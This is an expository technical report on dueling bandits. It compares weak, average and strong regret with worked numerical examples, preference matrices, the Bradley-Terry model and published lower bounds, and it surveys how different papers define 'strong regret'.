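# Weak, average and strong regret in dueling bandits, and the response pairs each one favours

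## Learning from duels: the setting and its terms

In the dueling bandit problem in machine learning, a learner has a fixed set of options, shows a person two of them at a time, and observes only which one the person prefers. The answers are noisy, so the learner needs many of them to work out which option is best, and in the meantime it keeps showing people options that may not be very good. The name comes from an older problem, the multi-armed bandit, which is named after the slot machine. In that problem, the learner pulls one "arm" per round and receives a number, such as the revenue from an advertisement. An arm is any option the learner can show, such as a search ranking or a restaurant. With a language model, an arm is a response, or a prompt or persona that produces one. A duel is one round in which the learner shows two arms and observes a noisy preference.

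Which pairs the learner should show depends on how regret is defined. Weak regret is how far the better of the two arms falls short of the best arm available, strong regret is how far the worse one does, and average regret is the mean of the two shortfalls. A pair with zero weak regret can therefore have high average and strong regret.

The dueling bandits problem began with search engines. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted to improve a ranking function using only its users' behaviour. Users don't give scores, and raw clicks are unreliable because people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. Clicks work better for comparing two rankers. The engine interleaves their results in a single list, and the clicks then indicate which ranker the user prefers. In that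 first version the arms formed a continuum, one for every setting of the ranker's parameters. At the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues worked on a version with a finite number K of arms in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their example was an intranet search product that ships with K built-in ranking functions and must settle on one for each new customer.

### The duel and the preference matrix

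In each round the learner picks two arms, i and j. The person prefers i with probability q(i,j) and j with probability q(j,i) = 1 − q(i,j). The learner sees which arm wins, but not by how much. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) assumes that these probabilities stay fixed over time and that each outcome is independent of earlier ones. When there are many users, q(i,j) can represent the fraction of them who prefer i to j.

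The preference matrix contains the probabilities for all pairs. In the three-arm example below, each entry is the probability that the row arm beats the column arm.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **C** | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The gap of one arm over another is the probability that it wins a duel between them, minus one half. A's gap over B is 0.10, its gap over C is 0.25, and B's gap over C is about 0.17. Swapping the arms changes the sign, so B's gap over A is −0.10. An arm "beats" another when its gap over that arm is positive, so A beats B even though B wins four in ten of their duels.

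The gap between two arms determines how many duels it takes to tell them apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that the better arm fails to win a majority of n duels is at most exp(−2n × gap²). To bring that chance down to 5%, 24 duels between A and C are enough, while A and B need 150. Halving the gap quadruples the number of duels, so a gap of 0.01 requires about 15,000.

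The extreme case is a self-duel, in which the same arm fills both places and its gap over itself is zero. Each outcome has probability one half whatever the rest of the matrix looks like, so neither outcome is evidence for one matrix over another. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) call such comparisons uninformative in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*. The learner may still choose a self-duel, which Bengs and colleagues describe as a full commitment to one arm, the natural final move for a learner that is sure enough it has found the best. In the search example, this means ending the experiment and showing everyone the results of one ranker.

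### What makes an arm the best

When rewards are numerical, the best arm is the one with the highest average, but with preferences "best" needs a definition. The usual choice is the Condorcet winner, the arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half, which is A in the matrix above. These three arms also have a total order (A, then B, then C), meaning that each arm beats all the arms after it. The first arm in a total order is always the Condorcet winner.

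A Condorcet winner can exist even when the arms have no total order. Bengs and colleagues give a preference matrix for four arms in which the first beats each of the others with certainty, while the second beats the third, the third beats the fourth and the fourth beats the second, each with probability 0.9. The last three arms form a cycle, which rules out a total order, but the first is still the Condorcet winner. A learner that only has to find the best arm does not need to rank the other three.

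A cycle that includes the top arm is more serious. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, there is no Condorcet winner. Even a small change to an orderly set of preferences can remove the winner. *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* (Sui, Zoghi and colleagues) gives an example with six arms, where lowering the best arm's chance of beating the third from 0.54 to 0.48 is enough. For such cases, *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) aims instead for the Copeland winner, the arm that beats the largest number of others, which always exists. Most of the theory of regret in duels still assumes a Condorcet winner, which is a real restriction but a milder one than a total order.

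The Condorcet winner may not have the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, and B always beats C. Against a randomly chosen rival, A wins 60% of its duels and B wins 70%. B is therefore the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average chance of winning, even though it loses to A more often than it wins. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) points out that a method for finding the Condorcet winner needs special care to avoid settling on the Borda winner.

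### Utilities and the Bradley-Terry model

Cycles disappear if one assumes that every arm has a hidden utility, a single number for how good it is, and that preferences depend only on differences in utility. Yue and Joachims made an assumption of this kind. In its most common form, the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability is a logistic function of the difference:

q(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j))))

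Two arms with equal utilities each win with probability one half. As one arm's utility advantage grows, its probability of winning approaches 1 without reaching it. The model can also be written by giving each arm a strength equal to the exponential of its utility, so that arm i beats arm j with probability strength(i) / (strength(i) + strength(j)).

The example matrix came from this model, with strengths 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. The utilities are the natural logarithms of those strengths, roughly 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The utilities of A and B differ by about 0.41, so the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + exp(−0.41)), or about 0.60, as in the table. Using the strengths directly is quicker and gives the same answer, 3/(3 + 2).

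A Bradley-Terry model with distinct utilities always produces a total order, because utilities are numbers on a line. It also satisfies two conditions that Yue and colleagues needed for their proofs. For three arms ordered from best to worst, strong stochastic transitivity means that the gap between the first and the third is at least as large as either gap between neighbours. The stochastic triangle inequality means that it is no larger than the sum of those two gaps. In the example, A's gap over C is 0.25, which is more than the larger neighbouring gap of 0.17 and less than the sum of 0.10 and 0.17. A matrix with a Condorcet winner can violate both conditions, so a guarantee that depends on them covers fewer situations than one that requires only a Condorcet winner.

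### Regret and how fast it grows

Regret is the loss a learner incurs by not showing the best arm, and cumulative regret is the sum of those losses over all T rounds. In the ordinary bandit, the loss in a round is the average reward of the best arm minus that of the arm the learner pulled. Duels don't produce rewards, so the loss has to come from the preference matrix. It is usually based on an arm's gap to the winner, which is the Condorcet winner's probability of beating that arm, minus one half. This gap is 0 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.25 for C. Each duel shows two arms, and weak, average and strong regret differ in how they combine the two gaps into one loss.

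The learner never observes its regret. When it shows B and C, the regret depends on how each would fare against A, but the feedback only compares B with C. Sui and colleagues identify this as a major difficulty of the dueling setting. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner at least observes a noisy measurement of the reward it is trying to maximise.

What theorists mostly ask about an algorithm is how its cumulative regret grows with T. A learner that never learns anything and keeps showing inferior pairs has regret proportional to T. Any slower rate means that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the slower rates differ a great deal among themselves, as the plain values of three functions show (with constants left out):

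| Rounds T | Constant | log T | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

If regret is of order √T, running four times as many rounds doubles the total loss. If it is of order log T, the loss keeps growing, but running ten times as many rounds adds only a fixed amount. Constant regret means that mistakes become so rare that the total expected loss stays finite even over unlimited rounds. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) proved a constant bound for weak regret, whereas their bound for strong regret contains a log T term.

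A log T bound does not always beat a √T bound. Bengs and colleagues distinguish bounds that depend on the gaps, which typically grow like log T, from bounds that hold whatever the gaps are, which grow like some root of T. Gap-dependent bounds usually have the gap in the denominator. Yue and colleagues, for instance, proved a bound of order (K / gap) × log T, where the gap is the one between the two best arms. With ten arms, a gap of 0.001 and a million rounds, this expression is about 138,000. But if all nine inferior arms trail the best by 0.001, showing two of them in every round would add up to a regret of only 1,000, whether weak, average or strong. The log T bound is true but useless here, while root-of-T bounds cover such near-ties.

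### Finding the best arm without paying for the search

A learner can instead aim for best-arm identification, where it has to name the best arm after as few duels as possible, with a probability of error no larger than some δ fixed in advance. It is not penalized for the quality of the arms it shows along the way. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) note in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, an earlier edition of the same survey, that the regret of a duel depends on which arms take part, whereas the number of duels counts every duel equally.

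The same number of duels can produce very different amounts of regret. Separating two arms with a gap of 0.01 takes about 15,000 duels. If one of the arms is the Condorcet winner, these duels add at most 150 to the regret, whether weak, average or strong. If both are bad arms that the winner would beat almost every time, each duel adds nearly 0.5, for a total of about 7,500. Yue and colleagues used a case of this sort to argue that tournament methods designed to find a maximum with few comparisons can do very badly on regret, because they may spend most of their comparisons determining which of several poor arms is the least poor.

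When only the number of duels matters, pairing two losing arms can also be worthwhile. Suppose the Condorcet winner beats some arm D with probability only 0.51, while a third arm beats D with probability 0.9. Ruling out D at 5% error takes about 15,000 duels with the winner but only ten with the third arm, since an arm that loses to any other arm cannot be the Condorcet winner. Saad and colleagues built an identification algorithm around this idea and proved matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors. The learner must first find the opponent that beats D so often, and their bounds include the duels needed for that search. The shortcut doesn't help under the Bradley-Terry model, because every losing arm's strongest opponent there is the Condorcet winner.

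One simple strategy uses identification to limit regret, and it also shows where log T tends to come from. The learner first identifies the best arm with error probability 1/T, then duels that arm against itself until the end. If it chose wrongly, it loses at most a fixed amount in each of at most T rounds, but this happens with probability 1/T, so the expected loss from a wrong choice is at most a constant. Identifying the best arm with error probability δ takes a number of duels proportional to log(1/δ), which is log T when δ = 1/T. By the Hoeffding bound, telling A from B this reliably takes about 350 duels when T is a thousand and about 700 when T is a million. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that the learner has to know T before it starts so that it can set its error probability.

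## Charging for the better, the mean or the worse arm

Write g(i) for arm i's gap to the winner, which is zero for the winner itself and positive for every other arm. When a learner shows arms i and j, its loss for the round is one of the following:

- weak regret: min{g(i), g(j)}
- average regret: (g(i) + g(j)) / 2
- strong regret: max{g(i), g(j)}

In the three-arm matrix of the previous section, showing B with C incurs a weak regret of 0.10, an average regret of 0.175 and a strong regret of 0.25.

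If the arms have utilities, the loss can come from those instead. An arm's shortfall is then the best arm's utility minus its own, and the three losses are again the smaller shortfall, the mean and the larger one:

- weak regret: u(best) − max{u(i), u(j)}
- average regret: u(best) − (u(i) + u(j)) / 2
- strong regret: u(best) − min{u(i), u(j)}

The minimum and maximum have swapped because the arm with the higher utility has the smaller shortfall. From here on, "shortfall" means either measure when the choice between them doesn't matter.

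### Six pairs under the three losses

Take a new set of four arms with utilities A 1.0, B 0.9, C 0.4 and D 0.0. Their shortfalls are 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. B is nearly as good as A, C is mediocre and D is bad. Six of the possible pairs cost the following:

| Pair | Weak | Average | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A,B) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| (A,D) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (B,B) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
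| (B,C) | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| (C,C) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Weak regret favours showing the best arm next to the worst, (A,D), over showing two copies of an arm that is almost as good as the best, (B,B). The weak regret is 0 for (A,D) and 0.1 for (B,B). Average and strong regret favour (B,B) instead, since (A,D) has five times the average regret of (B,B) and ten times the strong regret.

Average and strong regret rank (A,D) and (C,C) in opposite order. Under average regret, (A,D) is slightly better, at 0.5 against 0.6, because A's quality offsets part of D's regret. Strong regret depends only on the worse arm, so (C,C) is better, at 0.6 against 1.0.

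How good an arm X must be for (X,X) to incur less regret than (A,D) depends on the type of regret. Under strong regret, any X better than D is good enough. Under average regret, X needs a utility above 0.5, halfway between A and D. Under weak regret, no X is good enough, because (A,D) has zero regret and even (A,A) only matches it.

Weak regret depends only on the better arm in the pair. It is 0.1 when B is paired with itself, C or D, and zero for any pair that contains A, so (A,B) and (A,D) are equally good. Strong regret depends only on the worse arm, so it is 1.0 for every pair that contains D, even (A,D). Average regret depends on both arms. It is 0.5 for (A,D), and replacing D with B lowers it to 0.05, while replacing A with C raises it to 0.8.

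The three losses also differ in how many pairs have zero regret. Four arms make ten pairs, counting self-duels and ignoring order. The four pairs that contain the best arm, A, have zero weak regret, but only (A,A) has zero average or strong regret. With K arms and a single best one, K pairs have zero weak regret and one has zero average or strong regret. That one pair is a self-duel, which gives the learner no information, so every informative duel adds to average and strong regret. Weak regret is zero for the K − 1 informative duels that include the best arm, which is why it can stop growing when the other two cannot.

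### How far apart the three losses can be

For any pair, let a be the smaller shortfall and b the larger, so that 0 ≤ a ≤ b. Weak regret is a, average regret is (a + b)/2 and strong regret is b. The mean of two numbers lies between them, which gives a ≤ (a + b)/2 ≤ b. And since a is not negative, b ≤ a + b, which is twice the mean. Together:

weak ≤ average ≤ strong ≤ 2 × average

Weak, average and strong regret are equal when both arms have the same shortfall, as in (B,B) and (C,C). Strong regret reaches twice the average when the pair includes the best arm, so that a is zero, as in (A,B) and (A,D).

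The inequalities hold in every round, so they also hold for the sums over T rounds and for the expected values of those sums. Cumulative strong regret is therefore between one and two times cumulative average regret, and both grow at the same rate, such as log T or √T.

Average regret has no upper bound of the form c × weak regret, for any constant c, because the pair (A,D) has an average regret of 0.5 and a weak regret of 0. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always shows (A,D) accumulates 500 in average regret, 1,000 in strong regret and 0 in weak regret, while one that always shows (B,B) accumulates 100 under all three.

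The factor of two also limits how much extra strong regret a learner can incur by minimising average regret instead. Let P be the learner with the lowest possible average regret on some problem, and Q the one with the lowest possible strong regret. P's strong regret is at most twice its average regret, which is no higher than Q's average regret, which is no higher than Q's strong regret. So P's strong regret is at most twice the lowest possible. By a similar argument, Q's average regret is at most twice P's. The two learners can still choose different pairs, as (A,D) and (C,C) show. A factor of two may also matter a good deal in practice, even though it doesn't change the rate at which regret grows.

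Bengs and colleagues remark that when the number of rounds is known, the three definitions don't lead to fundamentally different problems, because most regret algorithms follow the identify-then-commit strategy from the previous section. Yue and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind to obtain the same bounds, up to constant factors, for weak regret as for the sum of the two gaps. This holds for algorithms that commit to a self-duel at the end. A learner that keeps A in every duel and goes on testing other arms against it does equally well on weak regret but very badly on the other two.

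### Binary regret

A simpler, binary loss depends only on whether there is a shortfall, not on its size. Binary weak regret is 1 when neither arm is the Condorcet winner and 0 otherwise, so its sum is the number of rounds without the best arm. Binary strong regret is 0 when both arms are the winner and 1 otherwise. In the table above, binary weak regret is 0 for the three pairs that include A and 1 for the other three, and binary strong regret is 0 only for (A,A).

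Binary regret has no separate average version in common use. One could give each arm a shortfall of 0 or 1 and take the mean, which would be one half for (A,D), but the usual binary strong loss takes the maximum. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, get the same strong loss by rounding the mean gap up to the next whole number. Gaps are never larger than one half, so any positive mean or maximum rounds up to 1, and average and strong regret are identical after rounding.

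Binary regret also doesn't reflect some differences that a user would notice. Binary strong regret is the same for (A,B), where both options are excellent, as for (D,D), and binary weak regret is the same for (B,B) as for (D,D). Chen and Frazier say they aim to reduce the fraction of time that the system fails to offer a high-quality item, but the binary loss they analyse is stricter because it counts (B,B) as a failure. When several arms are nearly tied for best, most of the binary regret may come from rounds in which the user lost almost nothing.

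To convert between the two kinds of loss, let m be the winner's smallest gap over any other arm. A round without the winner costs at least m and at most one half in weak regret measured by gaps. This gives:

m × (binary weak) ≤ weak ≤ ½ × (binary weak)

An upper bound on binary regret is therefore also an upper bound on gap regret, as Kolpaczki and colleagues point out for both weak and strong regret. Converting a gap bound into a binary one requires dividing by m, which can make the bound much larger. *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, 2024) bounds weak regret, measured in gaps, by a quantity of order K/m. To compare this with their own binary results, Wang and Ding (2026) converted it to K/m² in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*. With ten arms and m = 0.01, ignoring constants, the same algorithm has a bound of 1,000 on gap regret and 100,000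 on binary regret.

With utilities, the conversion uses the largest possible loss in a single round, which is the difference in utility between the best and worst arms. Chen and Frazier multiply their binary regret bounds by this number to bound utility-based regret. The resulting bounds are valid but can be very loose. In the four-arm example the largest loss is 1.0, so 200 rounds without A add at most 200 to the weak regret. If the learner showed B in all of those rounds, they add only 20.

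### Win probabilities, utilities and the choice of winner

Measuring shortfalls as gaps rather than utilities can also change which pair has the lower regret, but only for average regret. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an arm's gap to the winner rises with its utility shortfall but flattens out as it approaches one half. The smaller of two shortfalls is still the smaller after this conversion, so weak and strong regret rank pairs the same way on both scales. Average regret can rank them differently. Suppose C's utility is 1.4 below A's and D's is 3 below. In utility terms, (C,C) has the lower average regret, at 1.4 compared with 1.5 for (A,D). The corresponding gaps are about 0.30 for C and 0.45 for D, so in gap terms (A,D) has the lower average regret, at about 0.23 compared with 0.30 for (C,C).

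The two measures agree if one defines utility from the gaps. Chen and Frazier did this in experiments on 5,000 people's pairwise preferences among 16 types of sushi. They set an arm's utility to twice the probability that it beats the best arm. The best arm has probability one half against itself, so its utility is 1, and every other arm's utility falls short of that by twice its gap. Otherwise, the choice of measure depends on whether one cares about how many people would rather have had the best arm, which the gap describes, or how much worse off they are, which the utility difference describes.

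The best arm may also change from round to round. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) studies a version in which the learner receives a new set of options each round. It measures average and weak regret against the best option in the current set. In the setting of Kolpaczki and colleagues, the arms stay the same but preferences shift at unknown times, for instance when a different person starts using a shared music account. Regret then depends on the current preferences. If the new listener likes C best, (A,D) starts to incur weak regret, but the learner gets no direct signal of the change.

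The same three combinations work with another definition of "best" when there is no Condorcet winner or when a different arm is wanted. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, studies weak regret with the Borda winner. In the previous section's example, A beats B and C with probability 0.6, but B always beats C. Showing B with C has a weak regret of 0.10 when measured by the gaps to A, the Condorcet winner. The same pair has zero weak regret when measured by shortfalls in average win rate, because B is the Borda winner.

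If we put the Borda winner into the old formula, the loss for showing A in this example would be negative, because A's gap to B would be −0.10. The proof that strong regret is at most twice the average regret also requires that gaps are never negative. Measuring gaps in average win rates avoids the problem, because no arm has a higher average win rate than the Borda winner.

### What other papers mean by "strong regret"

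The names vary more between papers than the definitions do. All of these papers use "weak regret" to mean the loss for the better arm, whether the loss is measured in gaps, in utilities or as 0 or 1, but "strong regret" has at least four meanings.

Yue and colleagues, who introduced both terms in 2009, defined strong regret as the sum of the two gaps. Hilgendorf gives the same sum when describing the 2012 journal version of their article. However, Yue and colleagues also describe strong regret as the fraction of users who would prefer the best arm to a randomly chosen member of the pair, which fits the mean better. In the three-arm example from the previous section, 60% of users prefer A to B and 75% prefer A to C, so 67.5% prefer A to a random member of (B,C). Subtracting one half, A's score against itself, leaves 0.175, which is the mean of the two gaps, while their sum is 0.35.

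Most later authors kept the name "strong" but divided by two, so that it refers to the mean gap. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues use it this way, as do Hilgendorf and Kolpaczki and colleagues, who also write "average or strong regret" as if the terms were synonyms. Bengs and colleagues treat the mean as the ordinary definition of regret in duels and reserve "strong" for the maximum. Oh and colleagues call the mean "average regret", as this report does.

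Chen and Frazier define strong regret in two ways in the same paper. Their binary strong regret is 0 if both chosen arms are the best arm and 1 otherwise, which is the larger of the two arms' shortfalls when each is counted as 0 or 1. Their utility-based strong regret is the best arm's utility minus the mean utility of the two chosen arms. Wang and Ding also use both forms, with the binary loss in their theorems and the mean gap as an alternative.

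| Source | What "strong regret" means there |
|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Sum of the two gaps |
| Bengs and colleagues | Larger gap |
| Saad, Carpentier and colleagues | Mean gap |
| Hilgendorf | Mean quality of the two arms, compared with the best |
| Kolpaczki and colleagues | Mean gap, or 1 whenever the mean gap is positive |
| Chen and Frazier | 1 unless both arms are the best, or the mean utility shortfall |
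| Wang and Ding | 1 unless both arms are the best, or the mean gap |

Bounds on the sum, the mean and the maximum are easy to convert into one another. A bound of 500 on the mean guarantees at most 1,000 on the maximum, and a bound of 500 on the sum guarantees at most 250 on the mean and 500 on the maximum. Most published results on "strong regret" that don't use a binary loss are results about average regret, and they carry over to strong regret in the sense of the maximum with an extra factor of two. The binary loss needs more care because its conversion factor depends on the smallest gap, so no fixed constant covers every problem.

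### The applications behind each loss

Chen and Frazier justify weak regret with restaurant suggestions in food delivery apps such as Grubhub and UberEATS. The app shows some restaurants, and the customer's order from one of them reveals a preference. The customer loses out only if their favourite restaurant isn't on the screen. They also give the example of the live-streaming site Twitch, where a viewer is satisfied as long as the list includes the broadcaster they like best. For one of their simulations, they used reviews from 49 Yelp users, who had each reviewed at least 20 of 100 Las Vegas restaurants, to estimate each user's utility for each restaurant.

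Saad, Carpentier and colleagues give a similar reason from content recommendation and online advertising, where a provider offers a client two options and the offer fails only if neither is the one the client wants. In these cases, the customer needs little more than a glance to consider the second option. Average regret would be a strange measure here, since it is zero only when the same restaurant is listed twice, and even a pair (A,B) of excellent restaurants would incur regret. The argument assumes that people end up with the better option, which noisy choices don't guarantee.

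Interleaved search results are the standard example for counting both arms. A bad ranker fills part of the combined list with bad results, and the user has to read past them even if the other ranker is excellent. Chen and Frazier recommend strong regret for search because using the best ranker for both places makes all of its results appear.

That reason supports any loss that is zero only for (A,A), so it doesn't help choose between the mean and the maximum. Interleaving seems to favour the mean. If each ranker supplies about half the list, pairing A with D spoils about half of it, but the maximum would treat the whole list as D's. The maximum would also give the learner no reason to pair a doubtful ranker with a good one, even though doing so improves the list.

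Oh and colleagues mention clinical trials as a case where average regret is more useful than weak regret, because choosing the inferior option can have significant side effects. This is a persuasive case against weak regret, because a patient on the worse treatment isn't helped when someone else receives the better one. Whether average or strong regret fits better depends on who receives the treatments. If each duel gives the two treatments to different patients, the total harm is the sum of what they suffer, and average regret is half that sum. If the same patient tries both in turn and the worse one can do lasting damage, strong regret, the larger of the two arms' regrets, is closer to the actual harm, since the better treatment may not undo it.

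Bengs and colleagues introduce the maximum only as a stricter version of the mean. It suits situations where the worse option determines the outcome, for example when a single offensive or dangerous suggestion would drive a user away whatever appeared beside it. Hilgendorf's rule of thumb is that weak regret is appropriate when the worse option does not significantly harm the quality of the pair. If it does, the mean is reasonable when the better option can make up for part of the harm, and the maximum when it can't.

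## Why weak regret can stop growing while the others cannot

Suppose there are only two arms and A beats B with probability 0.7. The only informative duel is A against B, and because it includes A, its weak regret is zero. A learner can repeat this duel forever, gaining information each time, without incurring any weak regret. But each repetition adds 0.1 to average regret and 0.2 to strong regret, so to keep those low, the learner must eventually stop comparing the arms and pair one of them with itself.

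The number of duels the algorithm should run before it chooses a response depends on the length of the run. By the Hoeffding bound, 58 duels reduce the chance of choosing B to at most 1%, and they add 5.8 to average regret. But in a run of a million rounds, showing B as both responses until the end adds about 200,000, so a 1% chance of this adds 2,000 to the expected regret. With 173 duels, the chance of error falls to one in a million. Those duels add 17 to average regret, and the remaining risk adds 0.2. A longer run requires a smaller chance of error, so the number of duels needed grows with log T.

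### Testing the incumbent at no cost

With more arms, the learner tests the arm it currently believes is best, the incumbent, against another arm, the challenger. To rule out each challenger with an error probability of about 1/T, it needs on the order of log T informative duels per challenger. As the previous section showed, every informative duel adds to average and strong regret. Longer runs require more certainty and therefore more of these duels, so both kinds of regret keep growing with T.

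Under weak regret, the learner never has to stop testing. Once its incumbent is the best arm, it can duel that arm against each rival in turn with zero weak regret. If the incumbent is wrong, the same duels will reveal the mistake, because one of the rivals is the best arm.

Mistakes still cost something, but their total can stay finite. Suppose the learner works in stages and chooses an incumbent at the end of each one. The first stage takes n duels, and each later stage cuts the chance of a wrong choice by a factor of four. The number of duels needed grows only with the logarithm of the error probability, so stages of n, 2n, 3n duels and so on are long enough. The second stage incurs weak regret only if the first ended with the wrong incumbent, which has probability 1/4. For the third stage the probability is 1/16. The expected number of duels under a wrong incumbent is then at most

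n × (1 + 2/4 + 3/16 + 4/64 + …) = 16n/9

This is less than 2n, whether the run lasts a thousand rounds or a billion. The learner doesn't need to know T either.

An algorithm that never duels an arm against itself does badly on average and strong regret. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues ran a simulation with 150 arms and 100,000 rounds in which the winner beat every other arm with probability 0.9. Two of the algorithms they tested, including Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays, never duel an arm against itself. Even if such an algorithm included the winner in every pair, it would add 0.2 to its average regret each round, for a total of 20,000.

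### The log T lower bound for average regret

The argument so far leaves open whether a cleverer learner could get by with fewer duels. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, proved that it can't. For large T, the average regret divided by ln T is at least

Σ over losing arms i of [ min over arms j that beat i of (g(i) + g(j)) / (2 × d(q(i,j), ½)) ]

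g(i) is again arm i's gap to the winner, and q(i,j) is the probability that arm i beats arm j. The average regret of one duel between arms i and j is (g(i) + g(j)) / 2.

The function d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution become implausible under another. For a duel that i wins with probability p, compared with a fair coin, it is

d(p, ½) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

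The comparison is with a fair coin because a Condorcet winner wins more than half of its duels with every other arm, so repeated losses to j are evidence that i is not the winner. After n duels, a typical record is about exp(n × d) times as probable under i's true win rate as under a fair coin. That factor reaches T when n = ln T / d, which is the number of duels needed to rule out i using j alone. This number times the regret per duel gives one term of the bound. The minimum selects the opponent that rules out i with the least total regret, and the sum covers all the losing arms because the learner has to rule out each of them.

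The bound applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every preference matrix that has a Condorcet winner. Without this condition, a learner that always shows A with itself would be a counterexample, because it has zero regret when A is best. The condition also explains why the evidence is necessary. Raising a losing arm i's chances to just above one half against every arm that beats it makes i the winner. A learner that has rarely tested i can't distinguish this altered problem from the real one, so it will rarely test i there either, and its regret will grow too fast to meet the condition.

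Komiyama and colleagues had to treat self-duels separately in their proof, because a learner with low regret spends most of its time on these uninformative rounds. They also showed that the bound is the same for a learner that is told in advance that the arms have a total order.

Suppose there are five arms, the winner beats each rival with probability 0.7, and no other duel is more informative. A rival's win rate against the winner is 0.3, and d(0.3, ½) is about 0.082. Each duel with the winner adds 0.1 to average regret, so each rival contributes 0.1/0.082, or about 1.2. The four rivals together give about 4.9 ln T, which is 67 at T = 1,000,000. The bound is asymptotic, so 67 estimates the leading term and is not a guaranteed minimum for a run of that length.

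The table shows how many duels this figure is based on and how much they add to each kind of regret if the learner always tests a rival against the winner.

| Rounds T | Duels | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 336 | 34 | 67 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 448 | 45 | 90 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 672 | 67 | 134 | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,007 | 101 | 201 | 0 |

A real learner also incurs some weak regret before it has found the winner, but that part doesn't have to grow with T.

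For small gaps, the divergence d is close to twice the squared gap, so a rival with gap g to the winner contributes about ln T / (4g). Saad, Carpentier and colleagues restate the bound with squared gaps in place of the divergence, but with a different constant, which gives 10 ln T for the five-arm example, about twice the original value.

Sometimes the winner is not the best opponent for ruling out a rival. In the five-arm example, a duel between two losing arms adds 0.2 to average regret instead of 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if it provides twice as much information, which requires one arm to beat the other at least 78% of the time. Komiyama and colleagues give a four-arm matrix that meets this kind of condition. The winner beats each rival with probability only 0.6, while the three rivals form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. Testing all three against the winner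 gives an average regret of about 7.4 ln T, compared with 0.8 ln T for testing each against the rival that usually beats it. Over a million rounds, these come to 103 and 11.

Once the learner has found the winner, weak regret reverses the preference between these two methods, making the slower one better. Duels with the winner then add no weak regret, however many the method needs, while each duel between two rivals adds 0.1.

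### A lower bound for weak regret

An algorithm still incurs weak regret while it finds the winner. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues proved a lower bound on this regret for problems with K ≥ 6 arms in which the winner beats every other arm by the same gap Δ < 1/4, and the gap between any two of the other arms is at most Δ. For any algorithm, at least one such problem leads to a weak regret of order K/Δ or more if the run lasts at least on the order of K/Δ² rounds.

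The proof starts from a matrix in which arm 1 beats all the others by Δ and the others tie. A second matrix changes one of those other arms, k, so that it beats every arm by Δ, including arm 1. The two matrices differ only in the duels that involve k, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² of those duels. Since k could be any of K − 1 arms, the search takes on the order of K/Δ² rounds. Each round without k adds Δ to the weak regret, which gives a total of order K/Δ.

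This is a weaker kind of bound than the one for average regret, which holds for each preference matrix separately. An algorithm that starts with the right incumbent can do far better than K/Δ on one matrix, but it then has to do worse on another. For a large number of arms, the last inequality in the proof gives a lower bound of only about K/(144Δ), so K/Δ describes how weak regret scales, not its size. That scaling is exact because WR-TINF, an algorithm in the same paper, has a matching upper bound.

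The restriction on the other arms matters too. If losing arms beat one another by more than the winner beats them, the learner may be able to rule them out faster, as in the four-arm cycle above. Suppose there are 16 arms, the winner's gap over each is 0.01, and every losing arm has some opponent that beats it by 0.4. K/Δ is then 1,600. A second algorithm from Saad, Carpentier and colleagues looks for each arm's strongest opponent, and its bound here is about 110, ignoring constants. Each duel between losing arms adds only 0.01 to weak regret.

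### What near-ties do to a constant bound

A bound of K/Δ is constant in T but grows without limit as Δ shrinks. Over a fixed number of rounds there is also a simpler limit. If every losing arm is Δ behind the winner, no learner can lose more than Δ in a round, or ΔT in total. Weak regret is therefore at most the smaller of ΔT and something of order K/Δ. With ten arms and a million rounds, leaving out constants:

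| Gap Δ | K/Δ | ΔT | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0032 | about 3,200 | about 3,200 | about 3,200 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

The worst gap is where the two limits, K/Δ and ΔT, are equal. This happens at Δ = √(K/T), where both limits are √(KT). Other gaps are less bad because a larger gap makes the winner easier to find, and a smaller one reduces the regret from not finding it.

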